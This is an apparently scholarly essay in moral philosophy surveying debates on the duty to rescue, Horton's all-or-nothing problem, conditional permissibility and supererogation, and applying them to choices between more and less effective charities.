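On this account, someone has a requiring reason to help if, were he not to help, we could reasonably presume recognition failure. A permitting reason is one he can cite to defeat that presumption. A man who injures somebody to prevent a far greater harm can cite that harm, but if he did it to keep his tea from getting cold, he has shown how little the other person matters to him.

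Sinclair's clearest case of recognition failure is an unprovoked attack by someone looking his victim in the eye. A man who watches danger approach the person he is chatting with, and doesn't bother to say "Look out!", comes very close. The pond case is similar. We can move away from such cases by reducing what the other person stands to lose, until we reach pure benefits, such as a summer in Italy, that nobody has to justify withholding. We can also reduce the engagement, until we reach the cyclist who says "I didn't see". In Sinclair's view, she never had a requiring reason to save the child, so she doesn't need a permitting reason to outweigh it.

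Sinclair suspects that most donors are like the cyclist. Pummer's readers do know about global poverty, but Sinclair compares them to a cyclist who has been telling the authorities for years that sooner or later a child will get out of the school and die. Her general knowledge doesn't make her engaged with this child on this morning. Similarly, a donor knows that many people are in need but is rarely aware of a particular person's plight, so she can rarely be accused of disregarding that person.

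This also explains why Pummer's examples do not persuade Sinclair. The hiker has tapped the dot and read about the stranger, and we know that she has. Sinclair wrote before the life buoy article, but he could say the same about the button, since the person beside it has excellent evidence that one drowning man depends on her. It is hard to write a case clear enough for everyone to agree on without also engaging the potential rescuer.

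### Not knowing and not looking

Suppose a jogger shouts to the cyclist that there is a child by the water. He seems to be telling her about a reason she already had, and her ignorance seems to have excused her for not acting on it. But on Sinclair's account, the shout gives her a requiring reason she didn't have before.

Sinclair expects resistance here, which he thinks comes from the view that reasons exist from an impersonal, God's-eye perspective and people either notice them or don't. He cites Bernard Williams and Joseph Raz, among others, for objections and alternatives to this view. He doesn't try to refute it, and he says his own account may be mistaken. He only needs the view to be open to doubt, because then Pummer can't rely on examples alone and has to defend a theory of what reasons are.

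A more practical worry is that failing to notice can itself be wrong. A father who never checks on his small child in the bath upstairs can't defend himself by saying that he wasn't engaged. Sinclair accepts this, and also that the father's inattention can come from caring too little. But we already expect parents to watch over their young children. Nobody has a similar role towards every stranger, or at least anyone who thinks we do needs an account of negligence that explains why. That account can't assume that need plus the opportunity to meet it always creates a requiring reason, since the two sides disagree about this.

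This is a good answer for someone who has never thought much about poverty. It is less clear how it applies to a man who throws away charity appeals unopened because he knows he would feel bound to give if he read them. Sinclair doesn't discuss this case, but his account could condemn the man. He avoids the details because he has guessed them, which looks like deciding that other people's lives don't matter enough to read about. So Sinclair needn't favour everyone who looks away. But he does favour the man who was never interested over the woman who reads every appeal and gives to half of them, since only she has engaged with the people she leaves out.

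Sinclair himself raises the objection that need can't matter "only if those in a position to help happen to be interested". He replies that the intuitions Pummer relies on don't settle the matter. That may be so, but making the importance of need depend on donors' interest still counts against his view.

Pummer thinks that people have permitting reasons not to think about helping, as well as permitting reasons not to help, so nobody has to keep going over her justifications or apologise to everyone she hasn't saved. He and Sinclair can agree that a woman who spends an ordinary afternoon without thinking about malaria does nothing wrong, but they disagree about whether she needs a permitting reason for not thinking about it.

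Sinclair says that donors to charity are rarely aware of a particular person in need, which leaves room for exceptions. If a woman reads that a certain girl will go blind without an operation, and the woman's money would pay for it, she is more like George than like the cyclist. But the girl in a leaflet has often had her operation already, and the gift will help somebody else. Engagement also depends on how a charity presents its work, so a charity that can name one child would give its readers a stronger reason to donate than a charity that will prevent ten deaths but can't say whose.

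To test whether engagement requires an identified person, suppose the hiker's map instead shows a boulder heading for a hamlet of ten people, where it will kill one of them, and nobody can tell which. Refusing to pay for the bulldozer seems as bad as it did when one stranger was in the way. If Sinclair says that the hiker is engaged with all ten and their danger, it is hard to see why a donor isn't engaged with a district of five hundred children after reading that malaria will kill several of them this year. He could answer that engagement comes in degrees, and that a paragraph about a district produces less of it than a red dot and a rolling boulder. That is probably true of most readers, but a difference in degree seems a weak basis for saying that the hiker has a requiring reason and the donor has none.

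The cyclist is also an imperfect model for a donor, because she had only a few seconds to save the child and was looking at the path, whereas donors have all year. A closer comparison is a cyclist who knew that somebody would drown unless the gate was mended, and that she could mend it herself for $20 on any morning. If a child then drowned, her letters to the authorities would count for something, but she could not excuse herself by saying that she didn't see the child. Many people would say that she did something seriously wrong, even if they hesitated to say that it was as bad as watching the child drown.

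Sinclair leaves room for that judgment, writing that nothing he says rules out the possibility that failing to be an effective altruist is "a wrong unlike the wrong" of abandoning the child in the pond. This is a large concession, because Pummer only needs ineffective giving to be wrong, not wrong in the same way as walking past the pond. But Pummer can no longer simply carry over the verdict from the trains to donors, because whether the same reasoning applies to them depends on what the other wrong is. If it is doing nothing for the world's poor, a woman who gives $1,000 to a mediocre malaria charity hasn't committed it.

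### Face to face, or as part of a group

Sinclair bases the duty to rescue on a psychological fact about the rescuer. Other philosophers have looked for its basis in the relationship between rescuer and victim. Miller (2020), in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, argues that rescue is a duty of justice, that the victim has a right to it, and that others may use reasonable force to make a reluctant rescuer act. On this view, if a strong swimmer sits on a beach and watches a bather struggle, a non-swimmer may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea.

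Miller doesn't think this duty is part of a wider duty to prevent harm. In one of his examples, a man is hurrying to catch a weekly plane to Africa, where he will direct a famine relief operation that will stall without him. On the way he passes a drowning child. Miller thinks the man must stop, even if more people will die because he missed the plane. The example is very close to Igneski's choice between the pond and the malaria charity, and Miller's verdict is the opposite of Pummer's.

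Miller agrees that distance in itself has no moral significance, so he has to explain why being close to someone should create a duty. He says closeness usually means that the victim depends on this one rescuer. It also tends to bring the two face to face, often with a look or a few words, after which it would be appalling to turn away. And it places the victim in the area around the rescuer over which she claims some control, and for which she should therefore accept some responsibility. He allows that the duty may also hold in unusual cases without closeness, such as when a drone operator spots someone in peril through a remote camera and his is the only drone in the area. George would probably qualify too, since nobody else knows what is happening to Roman.

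Fiona Woollard defends a related view, on which people must make substantial sacrifices in an emergency if they are physically close to the victim, are the only ones who can help, or have a personal encounter with him. Pummer and Crisp (2019) reply to her in *Rescue and personal involvement*. According to an abstract of the paper for Stockholm University's *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, more precisely drawn cases suggest that personal involvement, as she understands it, is irrelevant to any duty to aid.

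Miller is blunter than Sinclair about people who avoid having to rescue others. He holds that a person who comes across a victim can't escape the duty by walking out of earshot. But nobody has to go where rescues are likely to be needed, and someone who carefully avoids such places is "something of a moral louse" but breaches no duty to the people he might have saved. Miller sees it as an advantage of his view that it limits how much morality can demand, since few people often find themselves beside someone who is dying.

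Miller thinks the presence of other rescuers matters a good deal, while Pummer thinks it irrelevant. For Miller, when several people could help, the duty falls on them as a group, and they must divide it fairly. Suppose five people on a beach can save five drowning bathers, and each ought to save one. Four of them walk away. The fifth saves one bather and could save the rest at a reasonable cost. Miller thinks she has a very strong reason to go back in, and perhaps a humanitarian duty, but not a duty of justice. Nobody may force her, and the remaining bathers can't complain that she wronged them. Miller compares this to a case in which Charles and Ben borrow Mary's car and return it damaged. If Ben won't pay his half of the repair, Charles doesn't owe it in his place.

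Critics reply that Mary can live with a dented car, while the bathers will die. Miller answers that if the fifth rescuer owed the same duty to all five bathers, the four she left could sue her as readily as they could sue the people who did nothing, and he finds that repugnant. But she could have a duty to save them and still deserve much less blame than the four who walked off, just as two drivers can share the fault for a crash unequally. Miller's example of a lifeguard who won't leave his lunch shows that the lifeguard should go first and that he owes compensation to a swimmer who goes instead of him, but it doesn't show that the swimmer's own duty is of a lesser kind.

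Miller thinks the main question about global poverty is always who has the responsibility, because millions of people and many institutions could help. Igneski's doctoral thesis, *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), offers another way to distinguish the pond case from poverty. She argues that people have a perfect duty to rescue and an imperfect duty to help the needy, and that the two require different things. Philosophers usually call a duty imperfect when it leaves some choice about when, how and whom to help. On this view, poor people's need creates a duty, but a donor who turns down one appeal hasn't necessarily breached it.

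Pummer groups such positions as the "Sparsity View", on which people in many situations have no requiring reason to help. He argues against it partly by imagining a world in which a person gets only one chance in her life to help anyone, by giving $1 to a charity that will save a distant stranger. It seems plausible that she must give. This is a problem for anyone who says that only face-to-face meetings create such duties. It is less of a problem for Igneski, since a person with a single opportunity has no latitude, or for Sinclair, who can say that someone told about that one stranger is engaged with him.

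### What this means for someone who gives

Pummer thinks the woman who is about to give $1,000 to the less effective of two charities acts wrongly. On Sinclair's view, that depends on what she has taken in about the people she could help. If she knows little about them, neither choice is like leaving a child in a pond. If she has read how the children at the better charity will die, and knows that her money would save ten times as many of them, she is much more open to the charge of acting wrongly. Careful donors are the most likely to be in that position. On ordinary views about ignorance, people who don't know the facts are also less to blame, but only while the facts are hard to find. On Sinclair's view, she would have that excuse until she actually engaged with the facts.

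Miller's account would leave a donor a great deal of freedom. He says that a rescuer who can save only one of two people may save either, and that the person left behind has no complaint, because saving one made it impossible to save the other. He is discussing a choice between one person and another, but if his explanation is right, a hundred people left behind for the same reason would have no complaint either. The good a donor could do by giving to the better charity would then be a reason to choose it, but she could give to the other without wronging anybody.

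An imperfect duty to help the needy is harder to apply, because we need to know what counts as enough. If the duty is to give a certain share of one's income, her $1,000 counts in full wherever it goes. If the duty is to relieve a certain amount of need, and the better charity relieves a hundred times as much per dollar, she would have to give the worse one $100,000 to match $1,000 given to the better one. She may still choose the worse charity, but she will take a very long time to do her part. So a duty that leaves her free to choose whom to help could give her almost as strong a reason to give effectively as Pummer's view does.

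Even if distant strangers have claims on her, those claims may be weak. Muñoz raises this problem with a choice between two lotteries. One gives Alan a 99 per cent chance of being saved. The other picks two people at random from ten billion and gives them a 99 per cent chance of both being saved. Pummer thinks there is more requiring reason to choose the second. But before the draw, each of the ten billion has only about a one in five billion chance of benefiting. If the strength of a claim depends on a person's prospects at the time of the choice, none of the ten billion has a claim nearly as strong as Alan's. And on partial aggregation, which Pummer is willing to accept, any number of tiny claims can fail to outweigh a very strong one.

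Large gifts to effective charities often resemble the second lottery, since they may be almost certain to save somebody while giving no particular person much of a chance. If claims work this way, a donor should favour charities that concentrate their help on identifiable people, even if other charities would save more lives. Pummer could answer that two people will in fact die if the donor chooses Alan, and that each of them loses a whole life, not a one in five billion chance of one. Muñoz suspects that Pummer believes this, but notes that *The Rules of Rescue* doesn't argue for it.

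## Whether saving one can be worse than saving none

Joe Horton raised the all or nothing problem in 2017. It arises for anyone who thinks that a big sacrifice is optional but that it is wrong to make one and do less good than the same sacrifice could have done. If both claims are true, it seems that a donor who won't switch to the better charity should give nothing.

### Horton's argument

Horton's argument about the collapsing building runs as follows, with Anna and Ben as the two children.

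1. The passer-by may save neither child, because saving anyone would cost her both arms.
2. It is wrong for her to save only Anna, because saving Ben as well would cost her nothing more.
3. If two of a person's three options are permissible and the other is wrong, and she is not going to take one of the permissible ones, she ought to take the other permissible one.
4. So if the passer-by is not going to save both children, she ought to save neither.

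Horton asks us to imagine that the rescuer is a bad person who dislikes Ben. She is willing to lose her arms to save Anna, but she will not save Ben. The conclusion implies that she ought to walk away and let both die, even though this does not help Ben.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two lines without the third, which we can call the bridge principle. Horton thinks the principle is intuitively correct and that countless cases confirm it. Suppose a man can say something nice about his friend's singing, something nasty, or nothing. The nasty remark is wrong and the other two options are permissible. If he isn't going to say something nice, he should keep quiet, as the bridge principle implies.

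In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Pummer argues that Horton has generalised from too few cases. Suppose a woman can do nothing, press a button that saves a hundred children, or press another button that saves the same hundred and also saves another child's foot. Either button will drop her into a pit of red-hot coals, where she will die in agony. Surely she may do nothing. It also seems wrong to press the first button, since the second would have saved the foot as well. The bridge principle then implies that if she isn't going to press the second button, she ought to let the hundred children die.

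Edward, in *Farewell to arms?*, also challenges the bridge principle, which Horton treats as beyond dispute. In the singing case, the nasty remark is worse than silence, so the man loses nothing of value by keeping quiet. In the coals case, pressing the first button is wrong only compared with pressing the second, and it is enormously better than doing nothing. But someone who wants to keep the bridge principle can still try to reject one of the first two lines.

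### Willingness to pay the price

Horton rejects the first line for some people. Under a principle he calls Optimific Altruism, a person who is not willing to bear a great cost to do good may do nothing, but a person who is willing must do as much good as she can at that cost, unless she has an adequate personal reason to do less. The passer-by is willing to lose her arms to save Anna, so she must save both children. If she won't, she should do the next best thing and save Anna.

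The conclusion still holds for a passer-by who is unwilling to save either child. Horton thinks this does no harm, because it doesn't discourage anyone who would otherwise have saved Anna.

Pummer replies that a person can be willing to do two incompatible things. A man who sees the children in danger might be willing to lose his arms for them and also, because he loves his arms, willing to let the children die. Suppose he walks away while still willing to help. On Horton's view, he has acted wrongly, whereas a man who was never willing to help has not. Pummer finds this odd, since morality presumably does not require less of "scrooges".

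Optimific Altruism also implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond duty. Anyone who makes one must have been willing to, and on Horton's view that willingness removed her permission not to. Horton accepts this, and suggests that being willing to make the sacrifice can still be supererogatory. That position is tenable, but it loses much of the appeal of the conditional obligation, whose defenders wanted to say that a woman who gives $1,000 to the best charity has done more than she had to.

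### Denying that it is wrong to save only Anna

Someone could say instead that morality only requires people to be good enough. If saving neither child is good enough, saving Anna must be too, since it is better. In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz rejects rules of this kind because they allow a person to do something gratuitously bad as long as she stays above the required standard. If the passer-by had one button to save Anna and another to save both children, such a rule would let her press Anna's and let Ben die for no reason. The fact that she might have stayed at home would not justify her choice to Ben.

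McMahan suggests a compromise in which saving only Anna is wrong, because the passer-by ought to do something else, but not impermissible, because it is better than something she may do. Pummer finds it difficult to see how an act can be wrong without being impermissible, and a passer-by who asks whether she may press Anna's button presumably wants one answer.

The Individualist Obligation Principle is meant to distinguish "wrong" from "impermissible". On this principle, saving only Anna is wrong because nothing justifies leaving Ben. But given that the passer-by won't save both, saving only Anna is permissible, because it goes a long way towards meeting what she owes each child and violates nobody's rights. Someone who saves ninety-nine children when she could have saved a hundred has done enough for her act to be permissible, but someone who saves only one of the hundred has not, because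 she has shown too little regard for the other ninety-nine.

This respects Anna's complaint that her death would do Ben no good. But she has the same complaint when there are ninety-nine other children in the building. Saving only Anna would then be impermissible as well as wrong, saving nobody would still be permissible, and the bridge principle would again imply that the passer-by should let Anna die. The defender would have to reject the bridge principle in this case. But a defender who is prepared to do that can also reject it for two children, and does not need to distinguish "wrong" from "impermissible".

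### How a wrong act can be better than a permissible one

The bridge principle is appealing largely because it seems obvious that a wrong act is always worse than a permissible one. Muñoz argues that people who believe in moral options have already given up the picture behind this thought, on which acts can be ranked on a single scale from bad to good and everything below a certain point is wrong. A single scale can't explain why the passer-by may stay outside when only Anna is in the building, although saving her would be better, and yet may not save only Anna when she could save Ben too. Explaining both verdicts takes permitting reasons, which Muñoz calls prerogatives, as well as requiring reasons. On his view, a permitting reason helps to justify an act without making it any better.

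Tucker's *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality* assigns numbers to the reasons in a version where the rescuer suffers severe burns, but the same numbers can be used for injured arms. Each child's life provides requiring reasons of 100, and avoiding the injury provides a permitting reason of 500. An act is permissible if the reasons that help justify it add up to at least the requiring reasons for each alternative.

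| Option | Requiring reasons for it | Total justification for it | Result with all three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save neither | 0 | 500 | Permissible (500 against 200) |
| Save only Anna | 100 | 100 | Wrong (100 against 200) |
| Save both | 200 | 200 | Permissible (200 against 100) |

There is more requiring reason to save Anna than to save neither child, so Muñoz counts saving her as the better act. It is still wrong, because the rescuer's reason to keep her arms helps justify only the option in which she does keep them.

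The numbers are invented, and if there were six children in the building, they would imply that she must go in. Critics can fairly object that we have no principled way of setting them. But solving Horton's problem doesn't require exact weights, because his argument assumes that the passer-by may save neither child. Any weights that respect that assumption, and don't count a loss she will suffer anyway as an excuse, will give the same pattern. In *Beyond reasons and obligations*, Knoks and Streit formalize this division between requiring and justifying, using a logic in which further considerations can overturn a conclusion, and apply it to solve Horton's problem.

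Readers disagree about Douglas Portmore's well-known treatment of the case in *Opting for the Best* (2019). According to Muñoz, Portmore denies that there is more moral reason to save one child than to save none. Portmore thinks that moral reasons must favour a permissible act over a wrong alternative, since otherwise it would be unclear how permissions could depend on reasons. Tucker reads Portmore as accepting that saving one is better. If Muñoz is right, Portmore's view is hard to reconcile with the case in which Anna is alone in the building. Saving her would be heroic in that case, and she stands to lose just as much when Ben is there.

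### What she may do if she won't do the best

Rejecting the bridge principle removes the argument for letting Anna die, but it leaves open what the passer-by may do once she has ruled out saving Ben. In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Pummer answers that she has a conditional permission to save Anna or save neither, given that she won't save both.

He gets this result from a rule about the options left once we set aside whatever the agent is not going to do. She may choose any of them that was permissible in the first place, and she may also choose the morally best of them. So she may save neither child, because that was permissible all along, and she may save Anna, because that is now the best option left.

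Saving only Anna is still wrong, whatever the passer-by has decided, and the conditional permission only replaces bad advice. Muñoz and Pummer explain that before the passer-by has ruled anything out, she should avoid saving only Anna, in favour of saving both. Once she has ruled out saving both, following the same advice would take her from the second-best option to the worst, which is saving no one.

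Pummer extends the solution to conflict cases, which include most choices between charities. Suppose the passer-by can save either one child or five others, and would lose her arms either way. Pummer thinks it is wrong to save the one. But if she isn't going to save the five, he thinks she may save the one or nobody. So if a donor refuses to give to the better charity, she may give to the worse one or keep her money.

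A case called Finger Pain is a problem for the 2019 rule. A woman can do nothing, sacrifice her own fingers to relieve a hundred children of severe finger pain, or make the same sacrifice to relieve those children and also save another child's life. It would be wrong to relieve the pain without saving the life. But if she isn't going to save the life and is willing to give up her fingers to relieve the pain, it would be strange to forbid it. However, her fingers may well matter more than the children's pain, which won't damage their health. If so, doing nothing is the best remaining option, and it was permissible in the first place, so the 2019 rule requires her to leave the hundred children in pain.

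That objection depends on counting her fingers when we decide which option is morally best. Muñoz and Pummer would not count them, because they think only requiring reasons make an option better and a person's own losses mainly give her permitting reasons. Relieving the pain would then be the better act, and the 2019 rule would allow it. Tucker is less willing to leave out the agent's losses. He thinks it is arguably morally better for a soldier to stay safe than to throw himself on a grenade to spare somebody a mild burn. If he is right about the grenade, and a hundred children's pain adds up to less than the loss of her fingers, Finger Pain is a counterexample.

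### The rule for conditional permissibility

Muñoz and Pummer gave up the 2019 rule for a different reason, based on a case of Frances Kamm's. A man has promised to meet a friend for lunch. He could keep the promise, break it to save a stranger's life by giving up a kidney, or break it to sit at home. He may keep the promise or save the stranger, but he may not sit at home. If he isn't going to keep the promise, saving the stranger is the best option left, and sitting at home was already wrong, so the 2019 rule requires him to give up a kidney.

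Kamm did not believe that missing a lunch date would leave her with such a duty. Muñoz and Pummer agree, and trace the mistake to the fact that the 2019 rule doesn't consider costs when it compares the remaining options. Their replacement, which they published in 2022, works as a procedure:

1. Strike out the options that the agent is not going to take.
2. Take one of the remaining options and compare it with each of the others that remain.
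3. In each comparison, ask whether the reasons that help to justify the option are strong enough to match the requiring reasons for the other.
4. If they always are, the option is conditionally permissible. Then do the same for the next option.

In Horton's case, the passer-by rules out saving both children. Saving Anna easily passes when compared with staying outside, since there is no requiring reason to stay outside. Staying outside also passes, because the loss of the passer-by's own arms justifies leaving Anna. The passer-by may do either, which is the result Pummer wanted.

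Now add a third child, Clara, and suppose that the passer-by can save nobody, Anna, Anna and Ben, or all three. She will lose her arms if she saves anyone. With all four options open, she may save everybody or nobody. If she rules out saving all three, she may save two or nobody, but she still may not save only Anna, because she would be letting Ben die without sparing herself anything. Saving Anna alone becomes conditionally permissible only if she also rules out saving two. So however many options she rejects, the procedure permits only the best remaining one or staying outside, not every act that is better than nothing.

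The man who skips lunch must then choose between saving the stranger and sitting at home. Saving the stranger passes, and so does sitting at home, because it lets him keep his kidney. This works only if permitting reasons depend on which options we are comparing. Keeping his kidney helps to justify sitting at home instead of going to the hospital, but not sitting at home instead of going to lunch, since he would keep it at lunch too. Muñoz thinks this is common sense, and he uses it to explain Kamm's original puzzle. The man may sit at home instead of saving the stranger, and may save the stranger instead of keeping his promise, but he may not sit at home instead of keeping his promise.

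| Case | What the agent rules out | What she or he may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Two children | Saving both | Save Anna, or nobody |
| Three children | Saving all three | Save two, or nobody |
| Broken lunch promise | Keeping the promise | Save the stranger, or stay at home |

Some people will think this is too lenient on the man, since he is breaking his word anyway and should at least do some good by it. Muñoz and Pummer call this sort of view "a kind of fanatical moral offsetting". They imagine a person who is going to press one of two buttons, each of which will make an innocent woman, Alice, lose her legs. The second button will also make him lose his own legs and save a stranger, Betty. On the offsetting view, he must press the second button. They point out that if he harmed Alice on Monday and could save Betty on Tuesday, nobody would think that Monday's wrong obliged him to give up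 his legs. This is a good reply when the harm and the rescue are separate acts. It is a little weaker when one act does both, although it's hard to see why the timing should matter so much.

As Muñoz and Pummer admit, anyone who accepts the procedure can still reach Horton's unwelcome conclusion by assuming that the wrongness of an act is itself a decisive requiring reason not to do it. That reason would remain after we struck out the option of saving both children, so the passer-by would again have to save neither. But saving only Anna is wrong because Ben dies needlessly, and he also dies if the passer-by stays outside. Counting the wrongness as an extra reason to stay outside treats the passer-by's avoidance of wrongdoing as worth more than Anna's life.

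### Whether staying outside is better

Tucker accepts this procedure and nearly all the verdicts, but he rejects the claim that saving only Anna is better than saving neither child. He thinks that permissible acts are always better than wrong alternatives, and that denying this makes moral guidance incoherent. He compares such guidance to a case in which a father tells his child to clean his room and not to do the dishes, while the mother says that doing the dishes would be better. Muñoz's view is divided in the same way, because it forbids the passer-by to save only Anna but ranks that act above staying outside.

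Tucker therefore thinks that adding Ben changes the ranking. If Anna is alone in the building, saving her is better than staying outside, but if Ben is there too, staying outside is better than saving only Anna. Tucker explains the change with a third feature of reasons, which he calls commending weight. It makes some acts better than others, but only when both are permissible or both are wrong. Benefits to others generally have more of it than equal benefits to oneself, which is why saving Anna is better when she is alone. Ben's presence makes it wrong to save only Anna, so commending weight no longer affects how that act ranks against staying outside.

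This doesn't lead back to Horton's conclusion, though it may seem to. If the passer-by isn't going to save both children, the two remaining options are conditionally permissible, so commending weight counts again and favours saving Anna. Tucker concludes that the passer-by then ought to save Anna, in the sense that this is the best remaining option, but is not required to.

Tucker's argument has some force, because it sounds odd to call a forbidden act better than a permitted one. But the oddness fades once we see that the two judgments rest on different comparisons. Saving only Anna is forbidden because of how it compares with saving both, but it is still better than staying outside. A doctor could consistently tell a patient to take the full course of tablets rather than half, and add that half would do more good than none. It is harder to accept that letting both children die would be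 better than losing one's arms to save one of them.

Seth Lazar and Christian Barry defend the same ranking on different grounds. They argue that Ben's presence creates a new moral reason against saving only Anna, because doing so now involves letting him die for nothing. Pummer agrees that this kind of thing can happen in some cases. Suppose a woman could give up both her arms to save one child's left arm, or to save that arm and another child's life. Saving only the arm is arguably so disrespectful to the other child that she should do nothing if she won't also save the life. Pummer thinks that saving only Anna may be disrespectful to Ben too, but that it is still heroic and better than doing nothing.

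Muñoz objects that Lazar and Barry's explanation can't be extended to the broken promise. Adding the option of lunch makes both sitting at home and saving the stranger ways of breaking a promise, so it should make both worse, yet only sitting at home becomes wrong. His own account covers both cases without supposing that the reasons for choosing one act over another change when a third option appears.

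The practical difference for the passer-by is small. Muñoz, Pummer and Tucker all think that she may stay outside and that it is wrong to save only Anna. But they also think she may save Anna if she isn't going to save both, so none of them has to tell her to let Anna die.

### Giving nothing to avoid doing wrong

Conditional permissions don't address the case of a woman who keeps her $1,000 merely to avoid the wrong of giving it to the less effective charity. If she can escape the conditional obligation this easily, it looks like a poor way of helping anyone.

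Pummer treats this as a separate problem from Horton's. In 2016 he gave two replies. One was that keeping the money is permissible but reflects badly on the person who keeps it. The other was that she may keep it only for a suitable reason.

The first reply fits the rest of his view better. The loss of $1,000 would be just as large whatever her motive, so if that loss can justify keeping the money, it presumably does so whether or not it is her reason for keeping it. But this reply leaves the exemption in place. The charity gets nothing, and the worst we can say is that she has shown an unattractive concern for her own record.

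On the second reply, keeping the money to avoid doing wrong is itself wrong, so the woman does not avoid wrongdoing by keeping it. But motives are usually mixed, and almost everyone who keeps $1,000 also wants the money. If wanting the money is enough to make keeping it permissible, nearly every donor who uses the exemption will qualify for it. If wishing to avoid wrongdoing removes the permission, the woman acts wrongly in keeping her money, while a miser who never thought about charity does not. Pummer made a similar objection about scrooges against Horton.

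An appeal to motive can't solve the all or nothing problem either. If the passer-by stayed outside out of spite towards Ben, that might make it wrong for her to do so. But she might simply want to keep her arms, which is as good a reason as anyone could have. She could then permissibly save neither child, but it would still be wrong to save only Anna. We would still have to reject the bridge principle to avoid telling her to let Anna die.

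The dispute about ranking affects what an effective altruist can tell the woman with $1,000. If Muñoz is right, giving to the less effective charity is wrong but better than keeping the money, so someone who cares about the people affected has a reason to go on giving even if she can't bring herself to switch. On Tucker's view, keeping the money is better until she has ruled out the more effective charity, after which the less effective gift is better. On either view, effective altruists should first ask her to switch, and if she refuses, nobody has to advise her to stop giving.

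## Supererogation: whether acts beyond duty must do the most good

Most philosophers who have tried to solve Horton's problem agree that it is wrong to save only Anna. Someone could object that the passer-by has no duty to sacrifice her arms for either child, so by saving Anna she has already done more than her duty, and nobody acts wrongly by doing that. A donor could say the same about her $1,000.

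But if a sacrifice is supererogatory, it follows only that the passer-by may refuse to make it. She could still have duties about how to help if she decides to.

### Three views of optional sacrifice

In *Supererogation and Optimisation* (2024), Christian Barry and Seth Lazar compare three views on whether acts beyond duty must do the most good. To see how the views differ, suppose a woman would be obliged to pay $200 to save a stranger's sight if nothing else were at stake. She can also save ten lives for $50,000, but she is allowed to refuse because that is so much money. For $50,200 she could save the ten lives and the stranger's sight.

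On the view that Barry and Lazar call Symmetry, reasons govern optional sacrifices in the same way as required ones. The woman would have to pay the $200 if it were the only cost, so if she gives the $50,000 she must add the $200. On Disconnection, she may choose freely once every way of helping goes beyond her duty. She may give the $50,000 and let the stranger go blind, even if saving his sight as well would cost her nothing more.

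Barry and Lazar defend a version of Asymmetry, an intermediate view. A person who makes an optional sacrifice may favour her own interests and concerns more than usual, but some choices are still wrong. The woman could perhaps keep the $200, but she could not let the stranger go blind for no reason. They set aside the view that duties become stricter for people who make optional sacrifices, because the objections to Symmetry apply even more strongly to it.

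Disconnection is the hardest of these to accept, since it would let the passer-by save Anna and, on a whim, leave Ben to die. Choosing between Symmetry and Asymmetry is more difficult. It seems petty to accuse someone who has just given $50,000 of doing wrong over $200, but the stranger's sight matters as much as it did before, and $200 is still a small price for it.

Most of the argument about charity concerns gifts that cost the same. Horton thinks that anyone who ought to save the greater number when rescue requires no sacrifice ought to do the same when it requires a large one. Barry and Lazar reply that this appeals to Symmetry, so it can't be used to support Symmetry. Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain what difference the sacrifice makes. If a woman will lose her legs whether she saves one stranger or two others, that loss can't justify saving the one instead of the two.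 A defender of Asymmetry needs another permitting reason, which the woman has only because her sacrifice is optional.

### Paying before choosing

McMahan thinks that helping becomes a duty once a person has taken on the burden that made it optional. In Kagan's burning building, the rescuer has already run the risk by the time she finds the child and the caged bird. She can now save the child with little or no further sacrifice, so she has the same duty as anyone else who can save a child that easily. She would have this duty however she got there, even if the people in the street had thrown her in against her will.

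McMahan gives the same answer to the question Pummer quotes, whether the only person to do any good could be the only one to do wrong. He raises it about the people outside Kagan's building and calls the reasoning behind it "specious". The people outside can't save the child without risking their lives, but the woman inside can.

He then changes the example so that the child is near one entrance and the bird near another, and there is time to go in only once. A rescuer who runs in for the bird is never able to save the child without further sacrifice. McMahan's explanation therefore gives no reason to think that she acts wrongly, if she was permitted to stay outside. Most donors are in her position, since they choose a charity before they give. He infers that if donors must give to the most effective charity, it is not for the reason that Kagan's original rescuer must save the child.

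McMahan, an effective altruist, doesn't welcome this result. He finds it counterintuitive that the rescuer may go in to save the bird, and he admits that the position of the doors seems morally irrelevant. He replies that the doors determine whether she can save the child without further risk. He wonders whether effective altruists could get donors to pay first and choose afterwards, but he doubts that trapping people into a duty this way would be permissible.

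His reasoning also has implications that he finds even less appealing. Suppose someone can defend a victim in two equally effective ways, both requiring so much sacrifice that they are optional. One would injure the attacker and the other would injure nobody. The reasoning seems to allow the rescuer to choose the way that injures the attacker. It also seems to allow a woman who need not have a child to have one in circumstances that would make the child's life worse, even if better circumstances would require no more sacrifice from her. He suggests that it may help to call such acts wrong without calling them impermissible.

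We can test whether timing matters by moving the danger. Suppose Kagan's building has one door and a corridor that forks, with the child to the left and the bird to the right. If the dangerous stretch comes just before the fork, the rescuer has already passed it when she chooses, so she must save the child. If instead each branch has an equally dangerous stretch just after the fork, McMahan's explanation no longer applies. Yet she runs the same risk and the same lives are at stake. It is hard to believe that moving the fire a few feet could make it permissible to save the bird.

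In a case with two buttons, like the one with Anna and Ben, the rescuer makes no sacrifice before choosing whom to save. Pummer, in *Impermissible yet Praiseworthy*, describes a similar choice between losing one's legs to save one stranger and losing them to save that stranger and another. If the rescuer chooses by pressing a button, there is no point at which she can save the second stranger without further sacrifice. If the duty to save the second stranger returned only after she had lost her legs, she would be permitted to save just one. But saving just one still seems wrong.

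McMahan agrees that the lesser rescue is wrong when there can be only one act of rescue, because the rescuer could save the other person at no cost to anyone. In the two-button case, however, "no cost" has to mean no *extra* cost. The rescuer at the two entrances can also save the child at no extra cost, since the child's door is no more dangerous than the bird's. McMahan could reply that the bird dies if she saves the child, whereas nobody loses if she presses the better button. But he says that the deeper explanation of these cases doesn't depend on whether the better rescue includes the lesser one. Arm Donor is also awkward for him. The bystander chooses a track before she loses her arm, so his explanation doesn't show why she must not save the one instead of the hundred.

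Extra sacrifice explains all these cases more simply. The rescuer in the middle of the building has no more to lose by saving the child than by saving the bird, and neither does the rescuer choosing between doors. This fits Muñoz's view that whether an act is right depends on how it compares with its alternatives. The order of events still matters, because before the rescuer goes in, she may avoid the risk by saving nobody, but once she has taken it, she no longer has that excuse.

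### Freedom that does not depend on cost

Perhaps a donor may choose the less beneficial gift for a reason unrelated to cost. The sacrifice is hers, and she may feel entitled to direct it. In 2016, Pummer considered the most general form of this idea, a "bare moral freedom" that depends on neither cost nor ownership.

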